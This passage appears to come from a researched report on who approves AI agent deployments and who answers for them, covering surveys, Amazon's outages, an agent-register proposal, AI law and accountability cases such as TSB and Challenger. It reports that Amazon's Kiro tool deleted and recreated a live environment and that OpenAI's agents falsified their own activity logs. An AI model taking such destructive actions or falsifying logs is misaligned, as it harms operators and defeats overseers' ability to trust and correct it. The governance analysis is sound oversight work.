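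A second much-quoted figure, 14.4%, comes from the vendor Gravitee. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an academic paper, cites it as the share of respondents who report that agents go live with full security and IT approval, and concludes that the overwhelming majority of new agents lack adequate review. Shadow AI Watch cites the same number as a share of agents. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose 100 companies have ten agents each, and 14 of the companies fully approve every agent while the other 86 fully approve nine out of ten. Then 91% of the agents have full approval, even though only 14% of the companies approve all of theirs.

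Other results suggest that reviewers do have some power. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. The survey's report presents this as a sign that governance arrives too late. It also means that someone at those companies could hold up a launch, which is more than the 14.4% figure suggests.

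The problem a survey finds seems to depend on what its sponsor sells. Companies that sell controls tend to find too little control. Zapier, which sells automation, based *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at large companies. The report finds that manual reviews and central approval boards can't keep pace and that governance is now the biggest barrier to wider use of AI.

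Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results than vendors do, but they have mostly studied other questions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about how they build agents, not who authorises them. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers twelve companies and reports much more limited use than the vendors do. Seven had got no further than assistants that write or explain code. Four used agents for bounded jobs, such as drafting documentation or analysing logs, and people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further. Twelve companies can't represent the whole economy, but the contrast suggests that some of the "agents" in the larger surveys may be fairly basic tools.

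Surveys of this kind record what respondents believe about their employers. A respondent who says the security team owns the decision may never have seen an approval form, and the published results include no comparison of the answers with company records.

### Three approvals and the gap between them

The consultancy Deloitte found that companies doing well with agents bring IT, legal, compliance and business leaders together to set policies, monitor performance and handle problems that staff escalate. The finding doesn't establish which of these leaders can stop a launch. Companies commonly make each group responsible for the part it knows best, though nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

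The business owner approves the agent's purpose and accepts the expected losses. Security or privacy staff approve the data it can see, the account it uses and the defences against people who try to trick it. The owner of each connected system, such as the payment system, approves what the agent may do inside that system. This division is sensible because a head of customer service can't judge an access token, and a security engineer shouldn't decide how many wrongful refunds the business can afford. But each approver tends to assume the others have covered the rest.

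At the retailer, the three approvers meet in September and approve the refund agent. The head of customer service takes responsibility for the agent's purpose and for $3,000 a month in wrongful refunds. Security checks the agent's new account, which can read orders and pay refunds up to $100. The payment system's manager agrees to accept requests from that account.

A week later, the agent keeps failing on orders that arrive in two parcels, because its account doesn't show the second parcel. An engineer with a queue of angry customers switches the agent to a shared account that finance staff use for corrections, and the failures stop. The shared account can refund any amount to any card. The $100 limit was a setting on the old account, so it no longer applies.

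All three approvals are still on file, but none covers what the agent can now do, and none of the approvers has a reason to look again. The head of customer service sees the same agent doing its job better than before. The account described on security's form still exists. The payment system's manager sees a familiar account paying refunds, as it does every day.

Baron's results suggest that this kind of failure is common. In that survey, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared accounts and 31% ran them under an employee's identity. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, and 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need. Only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a human's, so the retailer's finance team might be blamed for the agent's refunds. In a separate survey for the security vendor Zenity,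 the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations.

The retailer could close this gap by putting the limit in the payment system, so that it applies whichever account the agent uses. The retailer could also treat a change of account as an expansion of the agent's authority, which needs a new decision under Cuneo and colleagues' rule.

#### A misconfigured role at Amazon Web Services

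A similar incident occurred in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool customers use to track their cloud costs was down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's original story relied on four people familiar with the matter.

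Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role (a faulty set of permissions) and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The new safeguard suggests how the approval chain worked. Engineers allowed the tool to act, the role gave it access to a live system, and apparently no colleague had to agree first. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But neither account identifies who set up that role or who, if anyone, approved it.

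### Amazon's outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026 Amazon's shop began showing customers wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March its website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their account details. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the first failure and 6.3 million in the second. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts four high-severity incidents in one week.

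Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's technology, used the weekly operations meeting on 10 March for a "deep dive" into the failures. Attendance is normally optional, but he asked staff to come. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

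The note also contained a rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any change they made with AI assistance.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the same denial, specifically about junior and mid-level engineers.

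Both sides could be partly right about the rule. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the shop's most important systems. Under it, engineers reportedly had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. These measures seem to apply to critical changes whether or not AI was involved, so Amazon could have tightened its approvals without a special rule for AI. Treadwell may also have announced a rule that Amazon then dropped or never enforced. Outsiders can't tell without the text of the final rule.

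Later accounts mostly leave out the doubt about the rule. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and the Wharton business school's *Developments in Accountable AI* both present it as settled. Amazon says the rule doesn't exist, so a company that relied on these accounts could not assume it was copying Amazon's practice.

Amazon says the cause of the single AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", which seems strained because the bad advice came from an AI tool. The tool drew on an old wiki that would have misled a human reader too. But by calling the incident user error, Amazon puts the responsibility on the engineer who followed the advice. Somebody also decided to let the tool use that wiki and to let engineers rely on the tool, and Amazon's statement does not mention that decision. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, made a related complaint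 about the Kiro incident, saying that Amazon was working harder to defend its AI's reputation than its engineers'.

#### What the senior engineer's signature would add

Suppose Amazon did adopt the rule, or another company does. A senior engineer has ten hours a week to review 40 changes, or 15 minutes for each. AI tools then help the junior staff produce 100 changes a week. The senior engineer can spend six minutes on each, or keep to 15 minutes and leave 60 waiting. These numbers are invented, but participants in *Agentic AI in Industry* feared losing track of their own code as AI produced it faster than people could review it.

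Roytburg reports that Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the layoffs led to more urgent incidents for their units each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that mandatory sign-off adds to the workload of a much smaller team.

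A six-minute review can still catch some mistakes. A senior engineer might notice at once that the wiki page is three years old, which is the kind of mistake Amazon described. A queue can also help, because fewer changes reach customers each day and a failure is easier to trace to one of them. Treadwell reportedly wanted "controlled friction", so some delay may have been intentional. But a subtle fault in a long change could take an hour to find, and the record would not show whether the engineer signed after six minutes or an hour. If the change then fails, the senior engineer has to explain the approval, even though the schedule left no time to review the change properly.

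A company that wants senior engineers to review more carefully before they sign has to take other work off them or require their signature only for its most critical systems. One of the safety-regulated companies in *Agentic AI in Industry* required two people to evaluate code, which takes about twice the reviewing time. Finding out whether extra approvals reduce failures requires operational data on software releases.

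### A register with an owner and an expiry date

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an agent register in which each entry has a named owner, an expiry date, a one-line purpose written by the owner, and only the permissions that purpose needs. The agent stops on the expiry date unless someone renews it. They compare the arrangement to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited control in writing and can be revoked.

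The refund agent's entry might list the head of customer service as owner, the purpose "pay refunds of up to $100 for late or damaged orders", permission to read orders and create refunds, and an expiry date of 28 February. By then that manager has left. The agent stops when the entry expires, and anyone who wants to restart it has to become its owner and read its permissions. The switch to the finance account would also stand out to anyone who compared the entry with the agent's actual access. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a separate system to log what the agent does, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the incident that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

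An expiry date addresses a common weakness, the lack of a formal process for retiring agents. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, only 21% of organisations had such a process, while 59% said they clearly documented an agent's purpose and 68% said they reviewed permissions.

The register is part of a larger proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to say publicly who can stop it and who answers for saying yes. They set four tests for a real answer:

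- **A person.** A committee or a job title isn't enough, because someone has to be available afterwards to explain the decision.
- **A date** on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
- **A number** that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop** that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. An organisation that has done neither can pass by admitting it.

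Most companies would probably struggle with the last of these. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The retailer could find out in an afternoon by switching the agent off and timing how long refunds keep going through. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on.

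One objection is that a named owner becomes a scapegoat, or too cautious to approve anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this seriously and mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the decision rather than its outcome, and keep the evidence and objections on file so that one person isn't blamed for a whole institution's failure. They accept that this only reduces the problem. It may not reduce it much in a company that fires people after bad headlines.

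Another worry is cost, which Zapier's respondents would presumably raise first. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that signing for their work doesn't slow down surgeons, pilots or auditors, and that a company able to defend its decisions can deploy faster. They offer no measurements for either claim, and three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. They concede that oversight has fixed costs, which large organisations absorb more easily. A retailer with one refund agent could keep its register in a spreadsheet. A bank with 5,000 agents that all expire within a year would have about 20 renewals every working day, and whoever handles them could end up clicking through them like the support worker with 400 refunds.

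Companies can also game the record by giving fluent answers that are impossible to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many such answers. If an answer fails the four tests, they would publish it as a non-answer. For AI developers, they propose an outside supervisor who keeps the logs. An ordinary retailer would have no such supervisor, so its own auditors, who work for the company, would have to check its answers.

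A named owner also cannot stop an agent that acts faster than a person can react. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their proposal assumes working technical controls. They would require two people to authorise such an agent in advance, or not let it run at all. For the refund agent, an automatic daily limit is a better safeguard than an owner who reads the log on Monday.

The objection they answer least well is that a register can't expire an agent nobody entered in it. In the survey they cite, 82% of organisations had found agents they didn't know about. The retailer could deal with some of these by having the payment system refuse any agent without a current entry. This would work only if the payment system could recognise an agent, and it couldn't when the refund agent was using the finance team's account.

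## Law and enforcement: when a signature binds the company and when it binds a person

A customer who loses money because of the refund agent will normally claim it back from the retailer. The head of customer service who approved the agent probably won't be a party to the dispute. The customer's contract is with the retailer, and in most legal systems an employer also answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay. The approval form may be used as evidence of what the retailer knew, but signing it doesn't usually make the signer liable.

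### What protects the approver

A customer can sue an employee who personally commits a wrong, such as fraud or careless driving. A manager who approves a poorly tested agent has rarely committed such a wrong, because managers generally owe their duty to be careful to the employer, not to every customer. The employer could in theory sue the manager instead. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer recover its losses from a lorry driver who had backed into a colleague. Employers almost never sue honest staff, and some laws make it hard. California, for example, requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that follow directly from doing their jobs.

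Employment law protects the approver's job much less. In most of the United States, the retailer could dismiss the head of customer service the morning after the $60,000 weekend without proving that the approval was unreasonable.

Indemnity is a company's promise to pay a director's or employee's legal costs, and often any settlement too. Delaware, where many large American companies register, allows it for people who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can generally pay only the legal costs. The promise is worth nothing if the company has run out of money. In most cases Delaware doesn't require companies to provide indemnity, so a middle manager would need to have it in writing.

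Directors' and officers' insurance fills some of these gaps. It reimburses the company for indemnities it has paid, and it pays the individual directly when the company can't. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, and the law often forbids insurance against fines.

Suppose a group of customers names the head of customer service in a lawsuit, the defence costs $80,000, and the case settles for $200,000. If the retailer honours an indemnity, the manager pays nothing. If the retailer has gone bankrupt, the insurer may pay, but only if the policy counts a head of customer service as an insured person. If the policy covers only directors and senior officers, the manager could owe the whole $280,000.

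These protections work best against civil claims. They do much less against a penalty that a public authority imposes on a named person. An engineer can also lose a licence over a bad approval, and no insurer can replace it. UK financial rules forbid a firm from paying a fine the regulator imposes on an employee, or from insuring against it. An approver at a British bank could therefore have to pay such a fine personally, a risk that an approver at the retailer doesn't face.

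### What the AI rules require

The main AI laws and official guidance put duties on organisations. Some also call for the organisation to assign certain tasks to people, but none sets a fine for an employee who approves a deployment.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires about people | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models, if they sign | Roles for the board, executives and operational managers | None of its own; the AI Act's fines for developers reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
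| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Competent people to oversee the system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | No named approver | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | A contact for the government | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that choose to follow it | A division of responsibilities between decision-makers, technical teams and users | None |
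| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | A chief AI officer | No fines |
| Australia's policy on AI in government | Government agencies | An accountable official | No fines |

#### The EU code and its separate roles

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the AI Act. The lead drafters of its safety chapter assumed that the obligations it covers would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers are expected to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the organisation.

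The code describes one arrangement that a regulator will presume to be good enough. A board committee oversees the process. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how the company manages those risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangement works.

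This puts responsibility on the people who most want the release and gives someone else the job of checking them. That separation would be awkward for a company that had merged the two jobs. If the newsletter's account of OpenAI's reorganisation is right, the vice president in charge of both research and safety couldn't take the monitoring role. OpenAI could give that role to another executive, or try to show that it meets the commitment another way.

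Commitment 8 doesn't specify which of these people approves a release. The code leaves that to the company's own procedures, and a safety framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals those procedures require. Developers must keep records of key decisions and show them to the European AI Office on request, so an investigator could probably find out who approved a model, though the public might not be able to.

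#### Article 26 and the person who watches the system

Most companies that use agents will never sign the code. Article 26 of the AI Act is more relevant to them. It applies to organisations that use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sorts the retailer's job applications would be.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these organisations to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, they must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

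The recruiter who oversees the screening agent may not be the executive who approved it, but Article 26 makes it harder to assign oversight to someone with no power to intervene. A recruiter without permission to overrule the agent, or without time to read its output, would be poor evidence that the retailer had complied. If it hasn't complied, the retailer still pays the fine, which Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, says can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

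The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the 2027 date come under these duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, which gives companies a reason to describe later changes as minor.

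#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, puts its heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require them to identify who makes that decision.

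But a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. If OpenAI's chief executive approved a model at the High level without the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires, California's attorney general could ask a court to penalise OpenAI. The chief executive would owe nothing under this statute, and the company might not notice a $1 million penalty, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The rule also gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because breaking a vague promise is hard to prove.

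SB 53 probably helps reviewers more than approvers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities, or a manager who can fix the problem, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law does not protect someone who reports that a refund agent overpays customers.

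Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The other officers and directors will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know, which matters because ignorance is one of the main excuses Thompson considers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk lists two differences that affect reviewers and approvers. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and its law has no whistleblower protections.

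An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, went further on personal responsibility and would have required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The legislature then replaced the whole article. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what large developers must now tell the state, including their owners and "designated points of contact for government inquiries". A contact only has to answer the regulator's inquiries, and could be a junior lawyer who knew nothing about the model before its release.

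New York seems to be preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated team on 17 November, and that a separate state office has opened registration for large developers. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

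#### Governments as users

At least on paper, governments require more of their own agencies than of companies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires each US federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies must take minimum precautions with high-impact AI, such as testing it before use, but the chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system by giving written reasons. Anyone who later asks why an agency skipped a test should be able to find those reasons and the official who wrote them.

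Australia requires agencies to appoint accountable officials, but its guidance is less definite about who is responsible for individual decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* advises agencies to ensure that "the agency itself, or the relevant decision-maker" stays responsible when AI contributes to a government decision, but doesn't specify which. More usefully, it suggests recording the decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision needs judgement, and checking that this person can disregard the AI's recommendation.

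Singapore's framework recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among the leaders who set goals and limits, the teams that build and secure the agent, and the people who use it. It carries no penalties because it is guidance. Its main legal effect may be indirect, if a court or client asks why a company ignored well-known official advice.

### The UK's Senior Managers regime

British banks have had to attach responsibilities to individual executives since 7 March 2016, and the regime now covers most other financial firms as well. It works like this:

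1. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, and the regulator approves that person for the role.
2. The firm also keeps a map that shows how all the responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are visible.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business.
4. The regulator can act against that person if it shows that they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. This is the duty of responsibility.

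The regulator has the burden of proof. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A separate but similar conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulator's requirements. There is no fixed checklist for "reasonable steps", so a case is the best guide to what the term means.

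#### TSB's computer migration

Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed almost immediately, and so did technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and was to run it. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had led SABIS's Spanish arm before he joined the bank. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's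 systems unstable.

SABIS depended on 85 suppliers of its own and considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018 it asked those four to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about being ready by the 19th, although some tests were unfinished. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback of having another company run a copy of the Lloyds system.

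On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. One paragraph repeated that SABIS was prepared and would have met its obligations in time, and ended with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the board received a 972-page memorandum that included the attestation and recommended that the migration go ahead. The board papers did not include SABIS's letter, so the directors couldn't see how cautious some of it was.

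The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, found several things wrong with this:

- The confirmations were partly statements of good intention. All but one of them mentioned tasks or tests that were still outstanding.
- Abarca knew about the unfinished work but didn't ask for an updated letter before he signed. Nor did he check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it.
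- Some services had already moved to the new platform and had run into trouble. He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's abilities afterwards.
- He relied on the suppliers' contracts, which met the regulator's rules. The regulator wanted him to check what the suppliers were doing as well.

It concluded that his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position, but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

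The regulator set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of the £777,356.86 he earned in the relevant tax year. It gave no reduction for his cooperation or clean record, but took off 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks of that year's pay before tax. According to the Bank of England, TSB's two regulators had already jointly fined the bank £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much.

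The amount may matter less than the regulator's ability to penalise him at all. Every member of TSB's executive committee had signed an attestation, the risk and audit departments had given opinions, and the board had overseen the whole programme. This is the problem of many hands, but nobody had to estimate how much each signature contributed to the failure, because TSB had written down two years earlier that SABIS was Abarca's responsibility. His attestation differed from the other executives' only in including a paragraph about SABIS.

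Delay also weakens the case as a deterrent. The regulator published its decision in April 2023, almost exactly five years after the migration. An executive who expects to change jobs within three years may not worry much about a modest fine that would come after five years.

#### What this means for an AI agent

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat customers, says that AI falls under whichever senior manager is responsible for the activity that uses it, and has chosen not to create a separate senior-manager role for AI. The executive in charge of operations usually answers for technology, and the chief risk officer for the firm's risk controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects larger banks to make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of their models, which can include AI.

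Suppose a British bank wants to use the refund agent, and the supplier writes that its security tests are nearly complete and that it foresees no problems. A senior manager who tells the board that the supplier is ready would be repeating the mistake made at TSB. The manager would be safer asking which tests are unfinished, getting the results before signing, and showing the board the letter itself. If the agent had already misbehaved in a pilot, the manager would also need to find out whether the supplier had fixed the cause.

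It is less clear what counts as reasonable when nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does. A manager can check that the spending limit works, but can't check every conversation the agent might have. The regulators do not appear to have punished a senior manager over an AI system yet, so firms have to guess from cases about older technology.

### Executives who certify the accounts

In the United States, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to each sign a statement in every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have recently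 evaluated them, and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties for executives who certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements. The maximum is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the violation is wilful. Knowledge is difficult to prove. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the Act, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. US food and drug law avoids this difficulty by letting courts convict responsible executives who knew nothing of a violation.

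Studies of executive certification have found mixed effects on share prices. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a summer 2002 order that required executives of large companies to certify company accounts under oath. Share prices hardly reacted, whether or not executives certified on time. Investors may already have known which accounts to distrust. Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose when chief executives certified at banks, whose finances are harder for outsiders to read. A signature may therefore be more informative when people have little other information, as is often the case with AI agents.

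*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) reports that after 2002 companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. An executive can truthfully certify accounts that show a harmful cut. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also changed auditing and much else, so the study can't isolate the effect of executives' signatures. It still suggests that if executives had to certify an AI agent's test results, some might choose easier tests.

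Many executives now ask their subordinates to certify their own parts of the accounts before the executives sign. This can reveal problems, because a divisional accountant may refuse to sign. It can also create a chain in which each person relies on the one below. TSB's board relied on Abarca, who relied on SABIS, which relied on suppliers that still had work to finish.

#### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

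In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about how good the company's security was. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' updates and used it to enter customers' networks, including those of government agencies.

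A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. The judge rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls, but let it pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained, and it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC said that dropping the case didn't necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

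Security executives followed the case closely because it seemed to make them personally liable for a breach. The claim that survived longest was narrower and concerned what Brown had helped tell the public. An approver who signs off a weak agent is in a different position from one who also tells customers the agent is secure while colleagues are writing emails about its flaws. SB 53 similarly prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

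Brown also spent two years defending himself in a case that ended without any finding against him. Indemnity and insurance can pay for lawyers but can't do much about the lost time or career damage. A security chief who has watched this happen may become more careful, or may write less down.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish makes the best-known objection to holding individuals responsible in automated systems. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

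One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, reacted badly and the plane stalled. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but points out that they lacked practice because of automation and then had to take over from it at the worst moment.

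For the refund agent, the support worker who approves 400 refunds a shift could fill this role. If a large fraudulent refund gets through, the record will show that the worker approved it, but not who in finance set the staffing level that made the worker hurry. Amazon's description of its AI-related incident as user error may have had a similar effect.

A common reply is that organisations should assign authority and liability together, so that anyone who could be punished for a bad approval can also refuse it, see the evidence and take the time to read it. Abarca meets most of these conditions. He had designed the migration, chaired the committee that delivered it and been instrumental in an earlier decision to postpone it. He could have asked for another letter. The support worker meets none of the conditions, and fining the worker would not make the next agent safer.

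Companies can fake this pairing too. A retailer could give support workers a formal right to reject any refund but dismiss those who process fewer than 400 a shift. A better check would be to look at what happened to the last person who rejected one. If nobody has, the retailer could at least have a worker reject an invented refund and see whether anyone complains about the delay.

The reply is less convincing when the model comes from a supplier. The head of customer service has full authority over the launch but can't inspect the model, and a large AI developer won't open its records to one retailer. The regulator in the TSB case gave little weight to a similar difficulty, saying that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". That demand is reasonable for a bank paying another company in its own group to build a platform, but much harsher on a small firm that buys access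 to a model on standard terms.

Such a firm can still limit what it approves. The head of customer service may never know why the model grants a particular refund, but can require the payment system to reject any refund over $100. They can then watch an engineer test the limit and file the result with the signed approval.

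## Case histories: approvals given under schedule pressure

Accident inquiries are better than fines and court cases at explaining why someone approved a thing they had reason to doubt, because investigators can question everyone who took part. Fines and court cases can establish who was answerable for an approval, but rarely why they gave it. The fullest accounts of such approvals come from inquiries in spaceflight and aviation. The AI cases rest on company statements, leaks and testimony, so outsiders know much less about who said what.

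### Challenger and the signed fax

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the rocket's joints against hot gas, but cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly.

Morton Thiokol built the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, and NASA needed the company's confirmation that they were ready. Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA the night before the launch, when the temperature was forecast to fall to about 20°F (−7°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the boosters' O-ring seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past them badly. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained the danger, and the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund,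 recommended not launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted the launch to wait until April. His objection to the data was reasonable, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

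Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend a launch.

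NASA asked for a signed copy of Thiokol's recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. Kilminster signed in Utah and sent the page by fax. In it, Thiokol acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, and recommended launching anyway.

McDonald's refusal to sign was not a veto, because a colleague could sign instead. He kept arguing, and told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval received the conclusion but never heard about the dispute, much as TSB's directors never saw the supplier's cautious letter.

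NASA had called off a launch earlier that same day, after trouble with the hatch and then because of crosswinds. There was a written limit for wind, but no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the O-rings, and Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to invent one on the eve of a launch. It's much easier to refuse a launch when somebody wrote the limit down months earlier, before there was a launch date to meet.

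### Pressure or habit

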